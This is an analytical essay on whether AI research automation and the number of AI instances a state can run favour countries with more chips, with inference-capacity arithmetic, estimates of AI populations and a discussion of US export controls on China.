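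A multiplier of 2.3 is direct evidence that better research judgement can replace some compute, but it is less useful to a state with few chips than it seems. The figure refers to successive experiments on one chip, so the AI reaches the same result in less time, which is different from needing fewer chips at once. The tasks also gave quick feedback and never required a large training run, so they don't test whether AI can predict what will work at the frontier. Leading laboratories can use the same skill too, and if the side with the most chips also has the best AI for research, the gap widens. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 but did not count either as a frontier model.

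TasteVal also gives the AI a problem to solve, but much of research is choosing one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human research communities in broad direction but were far behind in their concrete approaches. The test is imperfect because a proposal can be good even if nobody published anything like it. But an AI that chose problems poorly would waste compute that it saved by running experiments carefully.

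### What Google reported about its own progress

Companies that already use AI for research can observe whether it speeds them up. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. These figures measure how quickly AI is taking over tasks, but not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

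In October 2026, Google said it saw no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

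If Google is right about the cause, more compute was still raising its output when AI already did much of the programming. That fits the idea that compute is a binding constraint, but Google didn't separate the effect of compute from that of organisation, or say whether the extra compute went into research or into training the model.

A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's help may have grown since the October report, or he may have meant faster releases rather than a faster rise in capability. OpenAI's pretraining progress also accelerated in 2026, but a backlog of earlier improvements explains that at least as well as AI assistance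 does.

### AI researchers run on chips too

The production function treats labour and compute as separate inputs. That is reasonable while people do the research, but AI researchers need inference compute. Whitfill and Wu write the labour supply as

L = H + A × K / c

where H is the number of human researchers, A is algorithmic efficiency, K is inference compute and c is the compute that one AI researcher needed at the start. Once AI does most of the work, H hardly matters and L depends on chips as well.

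This weakens a rival that has a tenth of the leader's chips. If both relied on human researchers and had equal talent, the rival's research output would be 0.18 times the leader's at σ = 0.5 and 0.43 times at σ = 2. With AI researchers of equal quality, the rival can run only a tenth as many researchers and a tenth as many experiments, so its output is a tenth of the leader's at any σ. Easy substitution of researchers for experiments no longer helps, because the researchers also run on chips. China's large supply of trained researchers, one of its strengths today, would count for less.

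The rival could fall far behind in algorithms if it had to discover everything itself. In the models that Tadepalli and Chan and colleagues use, a laboratory that always had a tenth of the leader's research effort would end up with algorithms about a tenth as efficient, if each doubling of effort doubles efficiency. With a tenth of the chips as well, it would have about a hundredth of the leader's effective compute. Copying should keep the real gap much smaller, unless the leader withholds its best models.

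Laboratories are already shifting chips towards AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so it may still be small. But unless OpenAI buys more chips, running these models leaves fewer for experiments.

The demand could level off if AI researchers run out of useful things to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas human work produced gains for longer. A laboratory in that position would benefit more from using its next chips for experiments than for running more AI researchers.

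Automated AI research needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to run experiments. If AI labour can't replace experiments, having many AI researchers makes each chip available for testing their ideas more valuable. If it can, a laboratory with more chips can run more researchers instead. A state with few chips benefits from automated research in either case, but a state with many chips can do more of it.

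## How many AI instances a stock of chips can run

A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model a state can run, whoever trained it. Egan (2025) notes in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that each additional instance takes more compute, as does letting a model think for longer. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many instances a stock of chips can run.

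### Instances per chip

A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token. An instance that writes at a steady speed therefore uses a fixed number of operations per second, and dividing the chips' capacity by that number gives the count:

instances = chips × speed × utilisation / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per instance)

Speed is a chip's rated number of operations per second, and utilisation is the share of it that does useful work. Take an H100, rated at about 10^15 operations per second, at 30% utilisation, and let each instance write 50 tokens a second. With 50 billion active parameters, the chip can run

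(10^15 × 0.3) / (2 × 5 × 10^10 × 50) = 60 instances.

An H100 can run six instances of a model with 500 billion active parameters. A million H100-equivalents could run 6 million instances of that model or 60 million of the smaller one. These are upper bounds, because the formula counts only arithmetic, and a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

### How memory lowers the count

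A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with the keys and values stored for the text the instance has handled so far. A server processes many instances in one batch, so it reads the parameters once for all of them, but it reads each instance's keys and values separately. Processing a prompt is faster because the model has the whole text at once and can handle its tokens in parallel.

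Consider a server with eight H100s, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory and can read 27,200 gigabytes a second. A dense model with 50 billion parameters takes up 50 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Suppose each instance works with 20,000 tokens of text and needs 5 gigabytes for keys and values, which is about what a model of V3's dimensions would need if eight groups of attention heads shared them. Running n instances at 50 tokens a second then requires

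50 × (50 + 5n) ≤ 27,200

so n is at most 98. The formula gives 480 for the same server, so memory cuts the count from 60 per chip to 12. If each instance works with 128,000 tokens, the server can run only 15, or about two per chip.

With 98 instances, the chips use about 6% of their rated speed. In *Ban the H20*, a guest post on ChinaTalk, Somala puts typical utilisation at about 10% when a model generates text, compared with 30–50% in training. At 10% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents could run 20 million instances of the smaller model or 2 million of the larger one.

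### Why the H20 is good at running models

The H20 has about a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and reads it faster (4,000 gigabytes a second instead of 3,400). In the example above, eight H20s could run 118 instances, 20% more than eight H100s. They would use about 44% of their arithmetic speed, while the H100s would use a much smaller share of theirs. Somala likewise reports that the H20 can generate 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at its peak.

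A million H20s count as only about 170,000 H100-equivalents, but their memory speed matches that of almost 1.2 million H100s. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, probably mostly for China. The export rules of the time limited chips' arithmetic speed, so they restricted training AI models more than running them.

Older chips also stay useful longer for running models than for training them. By Somala's figures, arithmetic speed has grown threefold every two years while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold, so a chip one generation old may still deliver 60–70% of the newest chip's performance at inference. Denying a state new chips should therefore limit its largest training runs sooner than the number of instances it can run.

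But the H20's advantage depends on the model. With V3's compressed attention, 20,000 tokens take up 1.4 gigabytes instead of 5, and memory speed would allow about 350 instances on the H100s and 420 on the H20s. However, 420 instances need 2.1 × 10^15 operations a second, even without the extra arithmetic that the compression requires, and eight H20s can do only about 1.3 × 10^15 in 16-bit format. The H100s can do six times as much, so they would run more instances. They also process long prompts much faster, which matters for AI agents that go through many documents.

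Somala argues that a 30-fold efficiency advantage would let China run twice as much inference as the United States with a fifteenth of the hardware. The 30-fold figure seems to be based on the price gap between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, which mostly reflects OpenAI's profit margin. American companies can also use DeepSeek's published methods.

### From training a model to running it

A cluster that can train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. With N active parameters and D training tokens, training takes 6 × N × D operations and running takes 2 × N per token. If training lasted T seconds and utilisation stays the same, the cluster can process 3 × D / T tokens a second. N drops out because a bigger model needs a proportionally bigger cluster to train in the same time. If each instance writes s tokens a second,

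instances = 3 × D / (T × s)

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 55 days, using 2,048 H800s. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so at the same utilisation the cluster could process about 9.3 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 190,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each. If utilisation fell to a third of its level in training, the cluster could still run about 60,000.

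*Counting AGIs*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how the researcher Tom Davidson applied similar reasoning to GPT-4. He estimated that its training cluster did 3 × 10^18 operations a second and that the model needed 10^12 operations per token. The cluster could therefore process 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing ten tokens a second each. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text of the model before, which gave 3 million and 30 million copies. By the formula above, the increase comes entirely from the extra text and depends on training taking no longer.

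### Estimates of AI populations

The best-known image of such a population is Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that the chips used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027. He also asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses, as a thought experiment and not a calculation.

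*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how many AI researchers one leading company could run on 6% of its compute. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from the chips OpenAI was using for inference in late 2025. Milkweed's *Compute as People*, a personal blog, works backwards from the prices companies charge for tokens. The table also includes estimates by Davidson and by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, both as given in *Counting AGIs*.

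| Estimate | Number of AIs | Chips | What counts as one AI | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 300,000 | GPT-4's training cluster | 10 tokens a second | 10^12 operations per token |
| Aschenbrenner | perhaps 100 million | Inference chips at the time of AGI | 1.7 tokens a second | Better models cost no more per token |
| Amodei | millions | Training cluster of about 2027 | 10 to 100 times human speed | Larger models and faster chips cancel out |
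| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 | 400,000 H100-equivalents | 230 tokens a second | 10 trillion parameters |
| Dean, late 2027 | 600,000 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 430 tokens a second | 2 trillion parameters |
| Epoch AI | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | 480,000 H100-equivalents | One human workday of output per day | 50 to 300 billion active parameters |
| Milkweed | 8 million | 4 million H100-equivalents | One hour of expert work per hour | Half an H100-hour per hour of work |

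Epoch estimated that GPT-5 handled about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on OpenAI's chips and the number and length of ChatGPT's messages. It converted this into a number of human workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, GPT-5's output equals that of 80 million workers. The second uses METR's software tests, in which GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's estimate of 7 million workers combines both approaches and covers only tasks that AI can already do.

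The range is wide mostly because estimates differ on what counts as one worker. Dividing the same compute by an estimate of the human brain's computing power would give only about 100,000 workers. *Counting AGIs* also gives a wide range for GPT-4, whose training cluster could support 52,000 to 5.9 million human equivalents. The result depends on whether a person's output equals 13 tokens a second or one, and on whether the model uses all its parameters for each token or a tenth of them. Milkweed estimates two workers per chip, while Epoch estimates about 15. Milkweed's figure is probably low because it is based on prices that include profit margins.

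Estimates that look far apart can imply similar output. Epoch's 19 trillion tokens a day come to 220 million a second. Dean's 600,000 copies in late 2027, each writing about 50 times as fast as a person thinks, would produce 258 million tokens a second. Dean's summary gives a larger figure for that time, about a million copies at 500 words a second.

Running copies faster also reduces their total output. Dean calculates that a thousand specialised inference chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The fast copies would together produce about a fifteenth as many tokens as the slow ones, because the chips would generate tokens for far fewer copies each time they read the model's parameters.

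Dean's estimates consider only memory speed, and those for early 2027 look too high given how fast the chips can do arithmetic. Running 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters at 230 tokens a second takes 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second, 3.5 times the 16-bit speed of the chips assigned to them. Some chips are up to four times as fast with 4-bit numbers, but even those would have to run at almost full speed. The estimates for late 2027 are more plausible because the model is by then a fifth of the size, and running the copies would take only about a quarter of the chips' 4-bit speed.

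Amodei's "millions" of instances is feasible at some model sizes and speeds. An instance running at ten times human thinking speed generates about 84 tokens a second. At 10% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents could run 12 million of these instances if the model has 50 billion active parameters, or 1.2 million if it has 500 billion. At 100 times human speed, a million instances of the larger model would need more than eight million H100-equivalents, before accounting for memory limits.

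### Cheaper models and longer reasoning

The number of active parameters affects how many copies of a model a chip can run more than most other choices a developer makes. By the formula, an H100 at 30% utilisation could run 81 copies of DeepSeek-V3 and 231 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only 29 of Kimi K3. Moonshot's pursuit of capability therefore means it can run about an eighth as many copies of Kimi K3 per chip as DeepSeek can of V4-Flash, its small model.

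Larger models have not always cost more to run. Aschenbrenner points out that by mid-2024 OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 than it had for GPT-3 at its release, and he assumes that such savings will continue. Davidson assumes that the cost of running a model rises with its number of parameters, but more slowly than the supply of compute.

Longer reasoning doesn't change how many instances the chips can run, but each instance gets less done. If each task takes ten times as many tokens, the same chips do the work of a tenth as many people. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put yearly growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. The remaining factor of about 1.8 presumably comes from more efficient models, faster memory and better software, so efficiency gains have recently outpaced any growth in tokens per task.

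This could change when AI reaches human level. *Counting AGIs* argues that a developer might reach that level sooner by letting a weaker model reason for a very long time, but could then run far fewer copies. Suppose a million H100-equivalents run a model with 500 billion active parameters at 10% utilisation. They would generate as many tokens as 12 million people thinking without a break. If the model needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person to do the same task, the chips do the work of only 12,000 people. The first AGI could therefore be scarce even for a company with a large stock of chips, and become plentiful only as it needs less compute to run.

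### How laboratories divide their chips

Companies also need chips for research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training, in 2025, whereas in 2024 more went to research and development. Anthropic's split was similar in 2025, with $4.1 billion (60%) for research and development and about $2.7 billion (40%) for inference, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI.

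According to Epoch AI, final training runs account for only a small share of R&D compute spending, from 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 to 22.6% at MiniMax over a slightly later period. A company can therefore run many more copies of a model on all its chips than on just the chips that trained the model. But if OpenAI had used every chip it had at the end of 2025 for inference, it would only have doubled the number of instances, and it would have had to stop its research.

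These figures leave out some of the chips that serve a laboratory's models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting that capacity could add about 25% to OpenAI's total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer may be unable to shift such capacity to research.

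Across the whole industry, inference takes up a larger share. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts it at two-thirds of all AI compute, up from a third in 2023. Activant is an investment firm, so its figure deserves less weight than Epoch's. The two figures are compatible, though, because the five best-equipped frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and many other companies run models without training large ones.

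Dean expects a leading company to reverse this trend near AGI. In the forecast for late 2027, serving customers takes only 13% of the company's compute, down from 33% in 2024, while research experiments take 35%, up from 4%. Running AI researchers takes 6%. The company could run several times as many of them but would choose not to, because that would leave too few chips for their experiments.

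## Whether running more AI matters more than training it once AGI exists

Suppose chip denial fails and China trains an AGI only months after the United States. Supporters of denial can still argue that a state with few chips could run few copies of it, and that the number of copies decides how much a state gains. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rival states reach similar AI capability within months of each other.
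2. From then on, a state's power depends on how many AI instances it runs, how fast and how well.
3. Inference compute sets that number.
4. Stocks of chips change slowly, so a state that starts with few copies stays behind.

The compute researcher Lennart Heim made this case in April 2025 in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, which RAND republished. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought this would matter little. He argues that a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product but can't supply a market. He compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and says the United States could employ roughly ten times as many as China, but his chart shows the United States with 77% of compute and China with 12%, a gap of six to seven times.

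*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise says that a state's economic power may depend on how many AI chips it has. Somala, arguing for a ban on the H20 chip, goes further and expects even a small early advantage in inference compute to compound, because reasoning models generate training data for their successors and automated researchers need inference compute to make discoveries.

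Some supporters of denial put the number of copies first, but Anthropic, which also supports denial, calls intelligence the most important of four fronts of competition. The other three are domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, however, China gains the advantage with slightly weaker models by adopting them faster.

### A lead of a few months

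Some theoretical work supports the premise that rivals end up with similar models. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) summarises a study that compared the best models with a "meek" model trained on a fixed budget. The gap in training loss between them eventually shrinks because each further increase in compute improves the best models less. But a small gap in loss can still separate a model that solves a problem from one that doesn't, so this support is weaker than it first appears.

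The main objection is that a lead of a few months could become a large gap in capability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first AI able to do all AI research might produce far more advanced systems within months, even without more chips. If so, a rival seven months behind would be competing against systems several generations ahead of its own.

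Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* presents an economic version of the objection, in which an early lead gets larger if growth keeps accelerating after AGI. Suppose an economy's growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles. Mathematically, its output becomes infinite on some future date, and until then it is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. A country seven months ahead of a rival on the same path is 10% larger than the rival when it has 70 months left, twice as large when it has seven, and eight times as large when it has one.

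The same arithmetic favours the country with more chips. If AI does all the work and two countries have equal models, seven times the chips means seven times the output. When the smaller economy is 70 months from the point where its calculated output becomes infinite, the larger is ten months away, so its extra chips give it a five-year lead. Real growth would run into physical limits long before either economy reached that point, but accelerating growth is no reason to care only about models.

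Whether leads last is an open question. A later RAND report contrasts the view that rivals imitate and catch up with the view that AGI could let a leader entrench itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded, but that rivals can converge in AI capability without converging in economic results. Those older leads lasted long enough to matter a great deal, so falling behind in AI could still be serious even if the gap eventually closed.

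### Better models against more copies

Many weak copies may be unable to replace one good model. Tadepalli points out that standard growth models imply there is some number of first-year computer science students who would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. In his own model, the tasks that only people can do set a ceiling on output:

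maximum output = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of research tasks AI can do, and σ is how easily one task can replace another, which he puts at 0.61. If AI can do 80% of tasks, a laboratory can never exceed 62 times what its people could do alone, however many copies of the AI it runs. By his formula, a laboratory whose AI can do 90% of tasks reaches that level with AI labour equal to about 87 times its human staff. The ceiling for that laboratory is about six times as high.

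The reply is that this ceiling matters most before AGI. An AI that matches skilled people at almost all cognitive work has an α close to 1, and two such systems differ mainly in how well they work and how much they cost to run. Running more copies can at least partly make up for these differences.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's recent data, each gain of 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubles how efficiently an AI uses compute for experiments. At this rate, a laboratory with a seventh of a rival's chips for experiments would need a model about 13 points better to match it. The best American model led the best Chinese one by nine points at the end of 2025, which would offset a nearly fourfold difference in chips. The rate comes from eight small research tasks, so it may not hold for other work.

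Adding this trend to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model raised the share of simulations in which better research judgement alone sets off an accelerating feedback loop from 51% to 88%. The result suggests that the quality of AIs matters more than how many are running, but it depends on the trend continuing well beyond today's models.

### When extra copies duplicate each other

If two teams make the same discovery, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of automated research have ignored this limit. In these models, research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. He imagines trying to double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find, install and test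 each improvement before starting on the next.

AI research has similar constraints. Each step of a training run depends on earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. A million AI researchers also need a million useful things to do and have to learn from one another's results. Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other's mistakes. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

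Trammell also gives reasons for optimism. Copies can share code, notes and experiment logs without years of training, so the switch from people to AI might bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Developers could also train copies to think differently from one another. If such methods improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the old models are right. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later, or it may only settle at a faster steady rate. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and finding the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

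The objection is much weaker outside research. A second copy that answers a different customer or checks a different tax return does as much useful work as the first. States would need copies for both research and other work, so the returns to extra copies depend on what a state wants them for.

### Two states with a sevenfold gap in chips

Suppose state A has seven million H100-equivalents for inference and state B has one million. Both run the same model with 500 billion active parameters. By the earlier estimate, A can run 14 million instances and B two million. A simple formula for the value of their work is

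value = Q × C^k

C is inference compute, Q is how useful the model makes each unit of that compute, and k measures the returns to extra copies. Seven times as many copies do seven times as much work if k = 1, but only 2.6 times as much if k = 0.5.

Comparing models of different quality requires an estimate of how much better training raises output. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* suggests that output is proportional to inference compute × (training compute)^c, with c around 1. With c at 1, doubling training compute doubles the output of each unit of inference compute. The table assumes this also holds for effective compute, which grows tenfold a year, so a seven-month lead in training multiplies Q by 3.8.

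| Returns to extra copies (k) | A's advantage with equal models | Lead in models B needs to draw level | A's advantage if it also leads by seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7× | 10 months | 27× |
| 0.7 | 3.9× | 7 months | 15× |
| 0.5 | 2.6× | 5 months | 10× |
| 0.3 | 1.8× | 3 months | 7× |

B is ahead only if its model's lead is longer than the one in the third column. With c = 0.5, the lead would have to be twice as long, and Epoch calls the value of c very uncertain. The state with fewer chips currently also has the weaker models, so the last column is closest to reality. In that column, A's chips contribute more than its better model if k is above about 0.7, and less if k is lower. So for routine work, running more AI matters more than having better AI, but for research it quite possibly matters less.

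Diminishing returns help B only if a better model can do something that extra copies of the weaker model can't, such as have ideas the weaker model would never reach. If a better model is just equivalent to more copies of the weaker one, duplication reduces the value of quality too, and B needs a ten-month lead for any value of k.

B can also concentrate its chips. If A spends most of its inference compute on chatbots and advertising while B puts all of its own into weapons design, A's national total is a poor guide to how the two compare in weapons design. In an emergency, though, A could reassign its chips, while B couldn't quickly get more.

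### Factories, laboratories and institutions

Copies of an AI can design a tank, but building it takes factories. If factories and AI labour combine according to the production function used earlier for research, with σ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.8 on factories, then having seven times as much AI labour raises output by only 21%. A rival with one-seventh as many copies could match that output with 27% more factories.

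China is strong in this respect. It installs about 52% of the world's new industrial robots each year, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). Institutions also matter. A drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs clinical trials, and more AI advice doesn't help a ministry that won't act on it.

Defenders of the claim can reply that much valuable work, such as programming, finance, intelligence analysis and attacks on computer networks, needs hardly any physical equipment. Extra copies of an AI would be useful there immediately. AI could also help to plan factories and direct the people who build them, so the physical limit should ease with time. It is hard to say how quickly, and the speed matters because a rival that already has the factories could use those years to obtain chips.

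### How fast a stock of chips can change

A country's stock of chips changes slowly through production but can change quickly through trade. China can't build enough factories within a few years to close its gap with America, and it isn't spending enough to do so. Chan contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that America's four largest cloud companies planned for 2026 alone.

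Imports work much faster. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how one measures the speed of Nvidia's newest chips. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that Washington's January 2026 policy allowed 900,000 H200-equivalents, which is about two years of Chinese production, or one year on Epoch's higher estimate of Huawei's output. That is a third of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents estimated to be in China.

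Beijing's reluctance kept actual sales far below the limit. But based on the figures, the gap in how many AI copies each country can run depends on decisions that either government could reverse within months, so a state that expects to win by running more copies can't treat its current lead in chips as settled.

### Training that consists largely of running models

Running AI is hard to separate from training it, because reinforcement learning and automated research both consist largely of running models. Cunningham and colleagues treat inference, experiments and training as three separate inputs, any of which could become the bottleneck, but the same chips can be used for all three.

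Epoch also lists several ways developers can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. Training a small model for longer than usual means it takes less compute to run, while letting a model try a problem many times and keeping the best answer uses more inference compute in place of training. In Epoch's formula with c = 1, a developer gets the most output by splitting its chips equally between training and inference, which is roughly how OpenAI divided its compute between research and inference in 2025.

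If A and B both give half their chips to training, A gets seven times the inference compute and a model trained with seven times as much compute, so its advantage is 7 × 7 = 49, not seven. A state with far more chips should therefore also have a better model, unless copying, theft or the spread of its chips over many competing companies cancels the training advantage. All three are plausible, and copying and the spread of chips already narrow the real gap. But the number of AI copies a state can run matters most when the training advantage has been cancelled, and a state that prevented this would gain more from its chips than Heim's comparison suggests.

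The best single measure of a state's position is therefore probably its total compute. Harithas proposes this measure in his CSIS essay for the whole contest between the United States and China. Using it doesn't require deciding in advance whether a chip is for training or inference.

Longer reasoning strengthens the case for counting chips. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* observes that if performance depends more on inference, having a model's weights, the file of its parameters, matters less than having access to chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the host Jordan Schneider concludes that longer thinking makes the case for export controls even stronger. MIT IDE's summary cautions that with longer reasoning too, exponentially more compute yields ever smaller improvements.

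### Whether Chinese chips are good enough

Chinese chips are already usable for inference. Somala reports that DeepSeek got 60% of an H100's inference performance out of Huawei's Ascend 910C. He also argues that China's scattered data centres suit inference. In 2023, many Chinese companies bought chips for models they later abandoned, and some advertised clusters of 10,000 chips that were actually separate groups in different places. Such hardware is poor for a large training run but can serve customers, since each server can run its own copies of a model.

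*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a Chinese bet on cheap power, domestic chips and efficient open models, and argues that the bet is more promising now that serving users is coming to dominate demand for compute. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* similarly argues that chips a quarter as efficient can still compete at inference where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. But electricity is a small part of the cost. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year, while the chip itself costs around $30,000.

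Quantity is the bigger problem. Replacing a million H100s takes 1.7 million chips with 60% of an H100's performance, which is more than all the AI chips Epoch expected Huawei to make in 2026. In one enforcement failure, according to RAND, TSMC unknowingly made about three million dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, enough for roughly a million H100-equivalents. Feith says in *AI American Dream* that the best Chinese chips are falling further behind American ones. The gap matters less for inference than for training, but running the same number of AI copies still takes more chips.

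### DeepSeek's limits on free users

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company, already has more demand than it can serve. On 16 November 2026, users of its free app and website began reporting new limits. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) describes daily quotas that some people used up in less than two hours and a limit of about 40,000 characters per input. Users also couldn't continue long conversations after seven days without activity, or in some cases three. Long conversations are an obvious thing to limit because they use the most memory. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) calls these the company's first real limits on free users, after milder ones in May on repeated requests and file uploads.

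The cause seems to be a surge in demand. 第一财经's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026) reports that weekly use of V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion two months later. OpenRouter can send requests to any company that hosts a model, so some of this work may have run on other companies' chips. DeepSeek's service had also failed fully or partly at least five times since the start of October, once for five hours.

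*The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) discusses the limits alongside the US rule on rented chips. The rule is very unlikely to have caused them, since the government filed it on the day they came to light and it took effect three days later. DeepSeek may also have had commercial motives. Developers found signs of a paid plan in the website's code, and companies often cut back a free service before introducing a paid one. But users who offered to pay couldn't do so in the app, which suggests that DeepSeek was trying to save compute more than raise revenue.

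The new limits did not apply to paying developers, who reach the models through a separate interface. An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, paid services and free chat. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors in July that the team knew how to train its models but was held back by compute. The rationing is good evidence that DeepSeek lacks inference compute, but it doesn't show that inference is more valuable to the company than training, because DeepSeek may have restricted free users to keep chips for its next model.

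DeepSeek reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in October, and investors expect much of it to go into computing. If the limits remain after DeepSeek has spent the money, the likely reason is a lack of chips, but if they disappear, money was probably the tighter constraint.

### What the claim means for chip denial

If the number of AGI instances running matters, denying China chips can work even after it has trained or stolen an AGI. A rival with the weights and a million H100-equivalents can run two million instances rather than 14 million. Chip controls would then have a second purpose, limiting how many instances a rival can run, but they would also have to accomplish more.

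Export controls would have to cover chips that are good at running models, even if those chips are poor at training them. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* warned of a Chinese order for 1.3 million H20s, which would have more than doubled China's stock of them. The order is equivalent to only about 200,000 H100s by arithmetic speed, but 1.5 million by memory speed. A limit on arithmetic speed alone would therefore miss most of the order's value for inference.

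The controls would also have to come early. Somala notes that the effects of a ban take longer to appear because older chips stay useful for inference. A chip sold in 2026 could still be running copies of an AGI in 2030.

Rented access is harder to police for inference than for training, because a large training run needs many chips working closely together, while a million instances can run in hundreds of unconnected places. The November rule requires a licence above roughly 750 H100s per data centre. A centre just below that limit could run about 1,500 instances of the larger model in the example, so a company would need more than 650 such centres to run a million. The rule treats centres that operate as a unit as one, but many small rentals through different intermediaries would be difficult to trace. Rented access is at least easier to withdraw than exported chips, since an American supplier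 can cut off a customer overnight but cannot recover a chip that is already in Shanghai.

The Institute for Security and Technology saw mixed signals in January 2026, when Washington reopened H200 sales while Congress was considering limits on cloud access. If the contest depends on who can run more copies of an AI, the sales were the larger concession, because the H200's fast memory makes it very good at inference.

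If AGI arrives before 2030, new controls on chipmaking equipment would come too late to affect who trains it first. The claim also weakens this argument against the controls, because they could still limit how many copies China runs in later years, when demand for copies would presumably be much higher.
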